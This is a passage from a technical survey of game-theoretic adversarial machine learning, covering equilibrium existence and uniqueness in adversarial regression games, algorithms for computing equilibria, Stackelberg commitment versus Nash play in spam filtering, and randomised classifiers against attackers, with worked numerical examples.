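where the brackets now also average over types. With only one player, this is just convexity: the further he pushes an action in some direction, the less he gains or the more he loses by pushing further. In a game, each player's slopes also change when the opponent moves, and monotonicity requires that these cross effects never outweigh the players' own rising costs. In a zero-sum game the cross effects cancel exactly, because whatever raises one player's slope lowers the other's. Zero-sum games that are convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's are therefore always monotone. General-sum games have no such automatic cancellation.

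T is strictly monotone if the expression is positive whenever β and β′ differ, and strongly monotone if it is at least some positive constant α times the squared distance between them. Guo and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if T is continuous and monotone and the joint strategy set is compact. If the set is not compact, they require that the slopes opposing extreme strategies keep growing as the strategies become more extreme. If T is strictly monotone, the equilibrium is also unique. If T is strongly monotone, a unique equilibrium exists even if the strategy set is not compact. The uniqueness theorem of Großhans and colleagues is a special case of the result for strictly monotone games.

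To prove uniqueness, suppose β and β′ are both equilibria. The inequality at β, tested against β′, gives ⟨T(β), β′ − β⟩ ≥ 0. The inequality at β′, tested against β, gives ⟨T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≥ 0. Adding the two gives ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≤ 0, so β = β′ by strict monotonicity.

### A unique equilibrium that fails the test

The original one-message game, in which the learner wants 1, the sender wants 0, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, has exactly one equilibrium, at w ≈ 1.574 and x̄ ≈ 0.288. It is not monotone. The slopes are 2x̄(x̄w − 1) + 0.2w for the learner and 2x̄w² + 2(x̄ − 1) for the sender. At w = 0 and x̄ = 0, the derivatives of these slopes form the matrix [[0.2, −2], [0, 2]]. The entry −2 means that a larger input gives the learner a strong reason to raise its weight. Only the symmetric part of the matrix matters for monotonicity, and averaging the matrix with its transpose gives

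[[0.2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The determinant is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the game is not monotone. A negative determinant here means that the cross effect outweighs the players' own curvatures in some direction. For instance, the expression in the definition of monotonicity is negative for a small move that raises w and x̄ in the proportion 1 to 0.5 (0.2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.3).

The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. They also depend on how the costs are scaled, even though scaling has no effect on play. Tripling the sender's cost function changes the matrix at zero to [[0.2, −1], [−1, 6]], whose determinant is +0.2. If the rules limit w to [0, 1.6] and x̄ to [0, 0.3], a range that includes the equilibrium, the tripled game is strictly monotone throughout and the original game is not.

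Brückner and colleagues allow for this rescaling in their theorem by multiplying the data generator's slopes for message i by c_{l,i}/c_{d,i}. But at w = 2 and x̄ = 1, multiplying the sender's cost by r gives a determinant of −16r² − 2r − 9, which is negative for every positive r. A game that allows this weight and the unaltered message therefore fails the test however the costs are scaled.

A larger λ does not help either if w and X̄ are unbounded. In the quadratic game, the product of the players' own curvatures grows more slowly than the square of the cross effect as w and x̄ grow together, so monotonicity always fails somewhere. Guo and colleagues' quadratic example leaves w and X̄ unbounded, so their uniqueness theorem does not cover it without added bounds.

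With limits and a larger penalty, the theory does give a usable guarantee. Let w and x̄ lie between 0 and 1, and divide each type's cost by c. For a small move of u in the weight and v in the input, the expression in the definition of monotonicity is the average over types of

2(x̄u + wv)² + 2λu² + (4p − 2)uv + (2/c)v²,

where p = x̄w and v may differ between types. The first term is never negative. Choosing v to make the rest as small as possible leaves [2λ − c(2p − 1)²/2]u². Since (2p − 1)² is at most 1, the average is positive if λ is larger than E_q[c]/4.

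This condition depends on the prior only through its mean. It is λ > 0.25 both for a sender known to have c = 1 and for a sender with equal chances of c = 0 and c = 2, so in this game uncertainty about c does not by itself require the learner to use a stronger penalty. With λ = 0.3, the equilibrium is unique in both cases. With λ = 0.1, as in the worked examples, the theorem does not guarantee uniqueness, and one has to establish it by solving the equations directly.

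### Contraction and other recent results

Some conditions for uniqueness do not use monotonicity. Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, assume that each player's marginal payoff responds more strongly to his own action than to all his rivals' actions combined. Updating every player's strategy to a best response then brings any two sets of strategies closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a map, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

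Their example has three firms that choose how much to produce, each with private production costs. A firm's own output changes its marginal profit at a rate of 2β + k, where β measures how fast the price falls with total output and k is the curvature of the firm's production cost. Each of its two rivals changes it at a rate of β. The condition is therefore 2β < 2β + k, which holds for any positive k. With four firms it becomes 3β < 2β + k, which fails if k ≤ β, even though the game is strongly monotone for any number of firms.

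The contraction condition is also stricter than the monotonicity condition in the one-message regression game. With a known c = 1, the learner's cross effect can be as large as 2 and its own curvature as small as 2λ, so the contraction condition requires λ > 1, while the monotonicity argument requires only λ > 0.25. But the contraction condition guarantees convergence when the players simply alternate best responses, which monotonicity does not.

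Su and Xu also treat games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. In such games, repeated best responses starting from the highest possible actions descend to the greatest equilibrium, and those starting from the lowest ascend to the least. If these two equilibria are the same, the equilibrium is unique. The one-message game does not have this structure, because the learner's best weight first rises and then falls as the input grows.

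Other results cover related games. Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026) study agents who compete over time to acquire a costly resource, such as shares or computing capacity. They prove that the game has a unique Bayesian equilibrium when the agents have a common prior, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) studies one adversary facing several learners. It replaces the learners' losses with an upper bound and shows that the resulting game has a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model. This result applies to an approximation of the original game, and other equilibria might exist in which the learners' models differ.

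### Computing the equilibrium

No efficient method is likely to work for all games of this kind. Guo and colleagues review the evidence. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game with finitely many actions is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class where solutions always exist but may be very hard to find. Deciding whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In some auctions, even finding an approximate Bayesian equilibrium is NP-hard. Some games are tractable, such as two-player zero-sum Bayesian games with a finite prior and regression games with convex and monotone costs.

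The main algorithms differ in what they assume and what they guarantee:

| Method | Costs it handles | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line search (2009, revised 2012) | Known | Conditions of Theorem 8 | Converges to the equilibrium |
| Extragradient (2012) | Known | Conditions of Theorem 8 | Converges to the equilibrium |
| Fixed-point iteration with a Taylor approximation (2013) | Private, quadratic | Finite means for the existence theory | None |
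| Projected reflected gradient with extrapolation (2021) | Private, any prior | Compact action sets that contain zero; strict monotonicity; slopes that change at a limited rate | Converges, at no stated rate |
| Randomised block updates (2021) | Private, K types | Compact action sets; bounded slopes; strong monotonicity | Expected squared error of order 1/t after t steps |

The simplest method is for the players to respond to each other in turn. For c = 1 this settled within a few rounds, but for c = 10 it does not settle. The learner starts from 0.909, the weight that suits the unaltered message, and moves to 0.967, 0.884, 1.005 and 0.833, with the sender responding each time. The swings grow until the weight alternates between about 0.40 and 1.55, and the players never reach the game's only equilibrium, at 0.932. If the learner instead moves only halfway to its best response each time,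 its weights are 0.938, 0.931 and 0.933, and they converge.

The line-search method of Brückner and colleagues decides how far to move at each step using the Nikaido–Isoda function, a weighted sum of how much each player could reduce his cost by switching to his best response while the other does not move. This sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the game with c = 1, suppose w = 0.909 and the sender has not yet altered the message. The learner cannot reduce his cost by moving, but the sender could cut his from 0.826 to 0.452, so with equal weights the sum is 0.374. At each step the algorithm finds both best responses, tries moving a fraction of the way towards them, and reduces the fraction until the sum falls by enough. Under the conditions of Theorem 8, such a fraction always exists.

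Finding best responses at every step, and again for each fraction tried, can be slow. The extragradient method needs only the slopes of the players' costs. It takes a trial step downhill for both players, measures the slopes there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. The trial step helps because simultaneous downhill steps can circle an equilibrium. In the zero-sum game where the learner's cost is x̄w and the data generator's is −x̄w, the equilibrium is at zero. An ordinary step of size 0.5 multiplies the distance from it by 1.118, so the players spiral outwards. An extragradient step of the same size multiplies the distance by 0.901, so they move closer.

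### Algorithms for private costs

With private costs, the learner must average over the data generator's types, and for most priors the average of a term such as c/(1 + c‖w‖²) has no simple formula. The 2013 algorithm of Großhans and colleagues therefore uses a Taylor approximation. Guo and colleagues' implementation replaces the data generator's best response with a first-order (linear) approximation and updates the strategies 20 times.

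The approximation can be poor when the types differ a lot. In one example, the prior gives equal probability to c = 0 and c = 2, and the line is the tangent to the best response at the mean, c = 1. At the equilibrium weight of 1.015, the line gives inputs of 0.743 for the inactive sender and 0.243 for the active one, but the true inputs are 1 and 0.327. A learner that iterated with this line until convergence would choose a weight of about 1.27. If the sender anticipated that weight, the learner's expected cost would be 0.44, compared with 0.33 at the true equilibrium and 0.68 for a learner that replaced the prior with its mean. The approximation therefore takes some account of uncertainty, but even if the iteration converges, it may converge to the wrong weight. Guo and colleagues class the method as a heuristic because it has no proof of convergence.

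Their own general algorithm works directly on the variational inequality. Let βₜ be the strategy pair after t steps. The algorithm measures the slopes at 2βₜ − βₜ₋₁, the point the pair would reach if it repeated its last move. It then uses those slopes to take a downhill step and, if the result is outside the permitted set, projects it to the nearest permitted point. Each step requires one evaluation of the slopes and one projection, whereas the extragradient method takes a trial step first and so needs two evaluations. The step size must be below 1/(100L), where L is an upper bound on how fast the slopes can change.

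After each such step, the algorithm mixes the result with half of an earlier point, which gets a weight of 1/t. Guo and colleagues include this pull towards zero, which fades over time, because without it the standard theory guarantees only weak convergence when the number of types is infinite. The errors might then keep oscillating across types, more and more finely, without their average square shrinking. With the pull, the average squared distance to the equilibrium goes to zero. The algorithm must still compute averages over the prior at every step, and Guo and colleagues suggest sampling methods for this. If the prior is continuous, a computer can store σ only approximately.

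If the prior has only K types, σ is a list of K transformed samples, so the problem has finitely many unknowns. There can still be many of them. With 1,000 messages, 100 features and 50 types, there are 100 weights and 5 million transformed entries to find. The randomised block method updates only some of these at each step. It draws one type at random according to its prior probability, updates the weights using that type's transformed sample, then updates that sample and leaves the other 49 unchanged. Each step therefore involves about 100,000 entries, regardless of the number of types.

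The step size must shrink in proportion to 1/t, starting from a value above 1/(2α), so the user needs a lower bound on the strong-monotonicity constant α. The expected squared error then falls in proportion to 1/t, and Guo and colleagues note that no algorithm can achieve a better general rate without further smoothness assumptions. The total work can still depend on K, because with 50 equally likely types the method updates each type's sample only once every 50 steps on average. It updates a rare type's sample less often, but that type also matters less to the learner's average cost.

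Guo and colleagues did not test either of these algorithms on data. Their experiments use the quadratic game and a method that minimises a single function of w, which in effect lets the learner commit first.

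## Equilibrium play compared with committing to a model first

A learner that commits first publishes its weights w, and the data generator sees them before he edits anything. The learner can then work out how each type would respond to any w it might publish. Let σ_w(c_d) be the best response of type c_d to w. The commitment solution is the w that minimises

V(w) = E_q[θ_l(w, σ_w(c_d))].

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) calls this kind of solution a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader knows the prior over its followers' types and chooses the strategy with the best expected result.

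At a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner minimises the same expected cost but takes the edits as given. The difference is visible in the slope of V:

∇V(w) = E_q[∇_w θ_l] + E_q[(∂σ_w/∂w)ᵀ ∇_X̄ θ_l].

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the messages stay fixed. The second is the effect of the edits the data generator makes in response to that change. If nothing restricts w, the first term is zero at an equilibrium, while the sum of the two terms is zero at the commitment solution. The second term vanishes if the data generator's edits don't depend on the model. It also vanishes in a zero-sum game with a unique worst edit, because that edit already maximises the learner's cost, so small changes to it have no first-order effect.

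In a general-sum game the second term usually matters. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that a player in a simultaneous game can only play best responses, whereas a leader can commit to a strategy that is not a best response if this induces the opponent to act in a way that is better for the leader. Having the option to commit cannot hurt the leader, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, 2014). This argument requires the follower to break ties in the leader's favour, but ties cannot arise in the quadratic regression game because the data generator has only one best response.

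### The one-message example again

In the one-message game, the learner wants a prediction of 1 and the sender wants 0, with λ = 0.1. Once a sender with c = 1 has responded, the prediction is w/(1 + w²), so

V(w) = (w/(1 + w²) − 1)² + 0.1w².

The minimum is at w ≈ 0.780, where the sender shrinks the input to 0.622 and the prediction is 0.485. Compared with the equilibrium, commitment lowers the learner's cost from 0.547 to 0.326 and the sender's from 0.712 to 0.378. At the equilibrium weight of 1.574, the first term of the slope is zero but the second is about 0.45, so lowering the weight by 0.01 would reduce the learner's cost by about 0.0045 if the sender could see the change.

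Plain ridge regression, which ignores the sender, gives w ≈ 0.909. Its cost after the sender responds is 0.335, slightly above the minimum and far below the cost of the equilibrium model. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 2, committing gives w ≈ 0.805 and an expected cost of 0.295, compared with 0.303 for ridge regression and 0.327 for the equilibrium model. An equilibrium model can thus do worse than a model that ignores the sender when the sender responds to the filter.

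That ranking depends on the numbers in the example. The table gives the learner's cost after the sender responds to each model. Except where stated, c = 1, the sender wants 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Version of the game | Commitment | Ridge | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.326 | 0.335 | 0.547 |
| c is 0 or 2 with equal probability | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.327 |
| c = 10 | 0.718 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
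| Sender wants −1 | 0.645 | 0.994 | 0.923 |
| Sender wants 1, like the learner | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| λ = 1 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Committing has the lowest cost in every row, as it must. Ridge regression has a lower cost than the equilibrium model in the first three rows and a higher cost in the others. In the original game, the penalty on large weights is small enough that the equilibrium weight rises well above 1, where increasing it further lowers the prediction. With λ = 1, the equilibrium weight is 0.489, slightly below the ridge weight of 0.5. The equilibrium weight is also below the ridge weight when the sender wants −1, because he makes the input so small that a large weight is not worth its penalty.

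The example is also unusual because it has only one message and one feature. The learner can respond to an edit only by rescaling a single weight, whereas a real filter can shift weight from one feature to another. The costs are also calculated on the training message, so they don't measure how well any of the models would generalise to new mail.

### Does probing make the learner a leader?

The main argument for the commitment solution is that spam senders can probe a filter with test messages. Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which a learner should play its Nash strategy: the sender is rational and plays his own Nash strategy, the equilibrium is unique, and the sender has no information about the model. Probing violates the third condition, and they conclude that playing the equilibrium may then be unwise for the learner.

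The sender also needs less information under the commitment solution. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a follower who sees the leader's strategy doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs, while a player in a simultaneous game needs the other player's payoffs to predict a strategy he can't see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the same point about attackers who observe the defence. In a regression game, a sender who can see w doesn't need to know the learner's prior q, though the learner still needs q to predict the sender's response.

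However, a provider does not publish its filter, and a sender who tries a few test messages learns only whether they got through. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that attackers may decide that gathering information is not worthwhile and act without it. They propose a model in which the attacker sees the defender's strategy with some probability and otherwise has to predict it. In the one-message game with c = 1 and a probability of ½, this model gives a weight of about 1.08 and a cost of 0.367. Both lie between the commitment and equilibrium values, so a provider that is unsure whether senders can read its filter can choose an intermediate weight.

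In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the people being classified have a prior over which classifier the learner is using, perhaps from seeing past decisions. The learner chooses how much to reveal, and may disclose a set of classifiers that includes the true one. People then change their features if the gain in their probability of a good outcome exceeds the cost of the change. In the Bayesian regression game, by contrast, the learner has the prior.

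For some problems, the choice between equilibrium play and committing first hardly matters. Korzhyk and colleagues study security games, in which a defender assigns guards or patrols to targets and an attacker picks a target. If the attacker can hit only one target and a condition on the patrol schedules holds, every commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. Among randomly generated games that did not meet the schedule condition, fewer than 6% had a commitment strategy that was not also an equilibrium strategy. The regression game lacks this property, as the gap between 0.780 and 1.574 shows.

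### Keeping the commitment

After a provider publishes w = 0.780 and the sender reduces the input to 0.622, the provider's best response is to raise the weight to 1.278, which cuts its cost from 0.326 to 0.206. When the sender adapts to the new weight, the provider's cost rises to 0.428. A provider that keeps refitting its filter to the latest mail, treating that mail as fixed, moves towards the equilibrium weight of 1.574. A provider can maintain the commitment solution only if it avoids such refits or accounts for the sender's response in them.

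*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it and the provider leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's results depend on how the filter changes in response to his new messages. A sensible spammer anticipates that change when he chooses his messages, so he leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the interaction approaches the leader-follower solution with the slower side as leader if the gap in speed is large enough and both sides learn well enough.

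They also show that following can be better for the learner. In their linear regression example, people want the highest possible prediction and can shift their features by a distance of up to B. Suppose B = 2 and the true weights have length 1. If the learner leads, everyone shifts by the full 2, which adds 0.4 to the learner's loss and gains people 0.4. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner cut its weights too far. Both sides then do better, since the learner's extra loss falls to 0.25 and people's gain rises to 0.5.

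This model has no constant term, however. If it had one, the learner could subtract a uniform shift under either order and would have no reason to follow. Their logistic regression example is more convincing, because only people with one of the two labels can shift. They prove that neither side in that example does worse when the manipulators lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better under that order with B = 2 when at least half of the examples belonged to manipulators. With B = 1, or when only a tenth of the examples belonged to manipulators, the order made no difference in the long run.

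In the one-message game, the learner does worse by moving second. If the sender moves first, he reduces the input to about 0.256, knowing that the learner will respond with a weight of about 1.55. The learner's cost is then 0.604, higher than at the equilibrium, while the sender's is almost unchanged at 0.710. Both would prefer the learner to lead. Senders' ability to probe a filter therefore doesn't by itself justify the commitment solution, which fits best when the filter changes slowly enough for senders to learn it and adapt.

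### Equation (9) of Guo, Jordan and Lin

Guo and colleagues define a Bayesian equilibrium by the two conditions given earlier, in their Definition 2.1. For the case where the data generator's loss is quadratic, they insert his best response into the learner's cost and minimise the result over w:

min_w E_q[Σᵢ c_{l,i} f_l(w, xᵢ − [c_{d,i}(xᵢᵀw − zᵢ)/(1 + c_{d,i}‖w‖²)] w, yᵢ)] + Ω_l(w).

They write that solving this problem, equation (9) of their paper, gives a Bayesian equilibrium. But the edit inside f_l changes with w during the minimisation, so solving it minimises V(w) and gives the commitment solution.

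The one-message game with c equal to 0 or 2 makes this easy to check. Equation (9) becomes

min_w ½(w − 1)² + ½(w/(1 + 2w²) − 1)² + 0.1w²,

and the minimum is at w ≈ 0.805. At that weight, the inactive type leaves the input at 1 and the active type sends 1/(1 + 2 × 0.648) ≈ 0.436. Definition 2.1 requires 0.805 to be the learner's best weight against these two inputs. By the best-response formula, the best weight is

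(1 + 0.436)/(1.2 + 0.436²) ≈ 1.033,

which would lower the learner's expected cost from 0.295 to 0.259. The learner would gain by deviating, so 0.805 is not an equilibrium weight. The weight that does satisfy the definition is 1.015. Nor does the difference come from the small penalty. With λ = 1, as in Guo and colleagues' own quadratic example, equation (9) gives 0.416 and the definition gives 0.485.

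The variational inequality agrees with the definition of equilibrium, because each player's slope is taken with the other player's strategy held fixed. The existence and uniqueness results and the two general algorithms therefore concern the equilibrium, but the spam experiments minimise equation (9) and so test the commitment solution. Equation (9) is still a reasonable objective for an email provider if senders can observe its filter.

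### Stackelberg prediction games

Brückner and Scheffer had already studied the commitment problem for a data generator with known costs, under the name Stackelberg prediction game. It is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem (the sender's) sits inside another (the learner's). Such problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by assuming that the sender's loss is convex and smooth and that nothing limits how he can change the features. Each input then moves along w, as before, so a single number τᵢ describes the edit from xᵢ to xᵢ + τᵢw. With the manipulation penalty used in the quadratic game, this number satisfies

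τᵢ = −(c_{d,i}/2) f_d′(xᵢᵀw + τᵢ‖w‖²),

where f_d′ is the slope of the sender's loss with respect to the score. A standard solver can search for w and all the τᵢ together, although it may find only a local solution.

If the sender's loss is the score itself, the problem becomes a support vector machine with uneven margins, a known type of classifier. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to put every training message on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The uneven version uses a larger margin for spam and a smaller one for legitimate mail, because the sender will push all scores down. The difference between the two margins grows as rewriting becomes easier and disappears when rewriting is prohibitively difficult.

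Brückner and Scheffer tested the approach on four email collections of about 75,000 to 170,000 messages each. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and compared the filters on each block by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. The table shows the number of blocks, out of 80 in total, on which one method was significantly better or worse than another.

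| Method | Wins–losses against logistic regression | Wins–losses against the Nash model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, sender with logistic loss | 57–5 | 16–14 |
| Commitment, sender with linear loss | 48–6 | 17–33 |
| Commitment, worst-case sender | 29–0 | 2–57 |
| Nash model | 72–0 | – |

Modelling the sender clearly helped, and assuming a purely hostile sender helped least. Whether the learner committed first or moved at the same time as the sender made little difference. The best commitment model beat the Nash model on 16 blocks, lost on 14, and did not differ significantly on the other 50. The Nash model had the better record against logistic regression. The advantage of the game-theoretic models shrank as the training sets grew.

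This experiment could not show the main benefit of committing, because the test messages came from real senders who had adapted to the filters in use at the time and had never seen the ones being tested. The results are good evidence that both kinds of model can handle changes in spam over the years, but they don't show which is better against someone who probes the model itself.

### Several learners and one attacker

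Spammers and malware authors usually write one attack for many targets. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* models N learners who choose their weights simultaneously and an attacker who sees all the weights before choosing a single transformed sample X̄. The learners act as leaders relative to the attacker but play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Each learner's choice of weights affects the others because it changes the attack they all face.

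Suppose that the attacker alters each example with probability β and cares equally, with weight c, about every prediction. At the unique equilibrium of the paper's approximate game, every learner minimises

‖Xw − y‖² + ½β(N + 1)c²‖z − y‖²‖w‖⁴.

This problem is convex, and each learner can solve it without knowing what the others choose. The last term resembles the ridge penalty but rises with the fourth power of the weights' length. It also grows with the number of learners, because an edit that works against many models is worth more effort.

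The paper derives this formula as an upper bound on each learner's loss, but one step of the proof omits a cross term. In the one-message game with a single learner, c = 1 and β = 1, a weight of 0.5 leads to a prediction of 0.4 after the attack and a loss of 0.36, but the formula gives only 0.3125. The final version of the bound adds an unspecified constant, which repairs the inequality but doesn't show how far the loss can exceed the formula. The paper's proof that the equilibrium model also solves a worst-case regression problem omits a similar term. The evidence for the model is therefore mostly experimental.

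These experiments used five learners and three datasets: quality scores for 1,599 red wines, median house prices for 506 areas of Boston, and maliciousness scores for 6,000 PDF files. The attacker tried to raise the wine scores and house prices and to lower the scores of malicious files. Unlike the senders in the spam experiment, he responded to the models under test, because he computed his attack from them. When the learners knew his parameters, their equilibrium models had lower errors under attack than ordinary, ridge and lasso regression (lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights). Without an attack, lasso did better than the equilibrium models on the PDF files. The equilibrium models mostly kept their advantage under attack when the learners' estimates of the attacker were wrong, and overestimating him was safer than underestimating him.

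Ridge regression did well in the one-message game, but in the house-price experiment, both ridge and lasso did worse than regression with no penalty when attacks were frequent. The paper suggests that their penalties, chosen by cross-validation on clean data, were too small for the attack.

### Pessimistic commitment

If the data generator has several equally good responses, how well the learner does may depend on which one the generator picks. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the leader randomises equally between two actions, leaving the follower indifferent between a reply that gives the leader a payoff of 2.5 and one that gives only 0.5. An optimistic model assumes that the follower chooses the first, and a pessimistic model assumes the second. Brückner and Scheffer's definition is pessimistic, but their assumptions guarantee a unique response in feature space, so the pessimistic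 assumption doesn't affect their solutions.

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) drops those assumptions. Its examples are a homeowner who misreports a house's features to get a higher valuation and a wine producer who misreports a wine's features to get a better quality score. The learner minimises the sum of its average squared errors on a set of fixed examples and on m examples that the adversary can alter. The adversary wants each prediction to be as close as possible to his target z. If several edits are equally good for him, he chooses the one worst for the learner.

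Benfield and colleagues limit manipulation instead of penalizing it, by requiring a cosine similarity of at least δ between the altered features and the original ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows, so δ = 0.95 allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees. They intend the limit to rule out implausible lies, such as an owner claiming that a house 4 km from the station is next door to it.

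But cosine similarity ignores length. If a house's predicted price is 0.5 on the paper's scale and the owner wants 0.75, he can multiply every feature by 1.5 and reach his target with a similarity of 1. The learner's loss on that house is then (z − y)² for any w near the original, so the altered example gives the learner no reason to adjust the model. The tie-breaking rule doesn't change this, because all the edits that reach the target give the same prediction, and the learner's loss depends only on the prediction.

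Benfield and colleagues' algorithm searches for points that satisfy a set of first-order conditions, which they derive for the commitment problem under technical assumptions that can fail. One condition requires the learner's slope to be zero with the adversary's data held fixed, as at an equilibrium. In the one-message game with c = 1, this slope is about −0.48 at the commitment weight of 0.780, so the conditions would exclude the true solution.

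Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, using 80% of each dataset for training. The number of examples they altered was a tenth of the size of the test set. They set the targets two standard deviations above the true values and drew each adversary's similarity limit at random between 0.8 and 1. They compared their model with ordinary linear regression and with a regression version of Brückner and Scheffer's model. The paper plots the mean squared errors but doesn't list them. The new model with δ = 0.95 had the lowest errors, at m = 1 for the wines and m = 2 for the houses. When many more examples could be altered, its error rose to roughly that of ordinary regression.

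These settings did best on the test data, and a learner that had to choose m in advance might do less well. The test adversaries also computed their edits against an initial model, not the model under evaluation. As in the spam experiment, the result is evidence that the new model resists attacks designed for another model, but it does not establish how the new model would do against an adversary who had studied it.

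Because the adversary edits the original features, Benfield and colleagues can also measure how far he moves each one. They suggest that features he barely moves, such as the chloride content of wine, are the most vulnerable because a small change is enough. But a small movement may just mean that the feature has a small weight and hardly affects the prediction, so the adversary has little reason to change it. In the quadratic game, he moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

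### Committing without a known prior

All of these methods except equation (9) assume the learner knows the data generator's costs. Adding a prior makes the commitment problem harder. Korzhyk and colleagues report that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard even in games with finitely many actions, and that no good approximation guarantee is possible unless P = NP. Equation (9) avoids this difficulty because every type's response has an explicit formula. But its objective is not convex, so a gradient method may stop at a local minimum.

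Whether a learner can find the best commitment through repeated play can depend on what it observes after each round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who faces a new follower in each round and initially knows neither the possible payoffs nor their probabilities. The leader's regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had used the best commitment from the start. If the leader sees only what each follower does, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. If it also learns each follower's type after the round, the paper's algorithm keeps total regret to about √T over T rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average.

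A spam provider is usually closer to the first case, because it sees the messages but not the senders' payoffs. If it assumes a form for those payoffs, it has some advantages over Bollini and colleagues' leader. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* assumes that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible follower type and only has to learn how common the types are. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) also starts from a set of attacker profiles. Its defender commits to a detection strategy based on its beliefs about which profile it faces, then updates those beliefs from what it detects.

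The learner in Zrnic and colleagues' work does not need a model of the opponent's payoffs. It publishes slightly perturbed weights, waits for people to adapt, measures its loss and uses the result to choose the next weights. If V is convex and people adapt fully between updates, the average excess loss over T updates falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4). This rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. The learner also has to leave each model in place long enough for people to respond.

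## Classifiers that randomise against an attacker of unknown aim

The regression games can have equilibria without randomisation because each player chooses continuous quantities and his cost is convex in his own choice. A filter that must either deliver or block each message breaks this condition. If it blocks every positive score, a spam sender gains nothing by lowering a score from 2 to 1, but lowering it from 0.01 to −0.01 gets the message delivered. His best response is either to leave the message alone or to edit it until it is just past the boundary. The learner then has a reason to move the boundary, and the sender to adjust his edit again.

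### A cycle of best responses

This card fraud example uses invented numbers. For every fraudulent payment, a bank handles ten legitimate ones, eight of €100 and two of €400. A fraudster can try either amount and keeps the money if the bank approves the payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank a quarter of the amount. Refusing €100 payments is never worthwhile, because it would cost 8 × €25 = €200 in false alarms and prevent a loss of at most €100. The bank therefore either approves everything or refuses only the €400 payments.

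| Bank's rule | Fraudster tries | Bank's cost | Fraudster's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | €400 | 400 | 400 |
| Approve everything | €100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse €400 payments | €400 | 200 | 0 |
| Refuse €400 payments | €100 | 300 | 100 |

If the bank approves everything, the fraudster tries €400. The bank responds by refusing €400 payments, and the fraudster switches to €100. Now every €400 payment is legitimate, so the bank goes back to approving everything. Because this cycle repeats, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

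The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. When the bank refuses €400 payments with probability 3/4, the fraudster gains 100 on average from either amount. When he tries each amount half the time, refusing €400 payments prevents an average loss of 200, which equals the cost of the false alarms. The bank's average cost is 250, compared with at least 300 under any fixed rule that the fraudster knew.

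*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that its zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker has no Nash equilibrium when both play deterministically, and that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, the paper's randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which every fixed threshold is right only half the time and a random threshold does better.

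### Randomised prediction games

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to add randomisation to the games of Brückner and colleagues. The learner chooses a probability distribution over weights w, and the data generator chooses one over transformed samples X̄. Each player wants to minimise its expected cost, and both players know both expected cost functions, so neither has a private type.

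An equilibrium exists if the permitted distributions form a compact convex set and the expected costs are continuous and quasi-convex in each player's own parameters. A cost is quasi-convex if the choices that keep it below any given level form a convex set. The equilibrium is unique if the expected costs are also smooth and convex, and the product of their smallest curvatures exceeds the largest squared size of the average cross effect between the players. Games without randomisation have a similar condition for uniqueness.

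In the version that Rota Bulò and colleagues tested, the learner is a linear support vector machine. It draws its weights, and the data generator draws its inputs, from normal distributions whose means and variances they choose. Randomising doesn't help either player here. Both cost functions are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the learner's average cost over a spread of weights is at least as high as its cost at the mean weights, and the same is true for the data generator and its inputs. At an equilibrium, both players therefore choose the smallest variance allowed, which in the experiments was 10⁻⁶ for each weight and 10⁻³ for each input feature.

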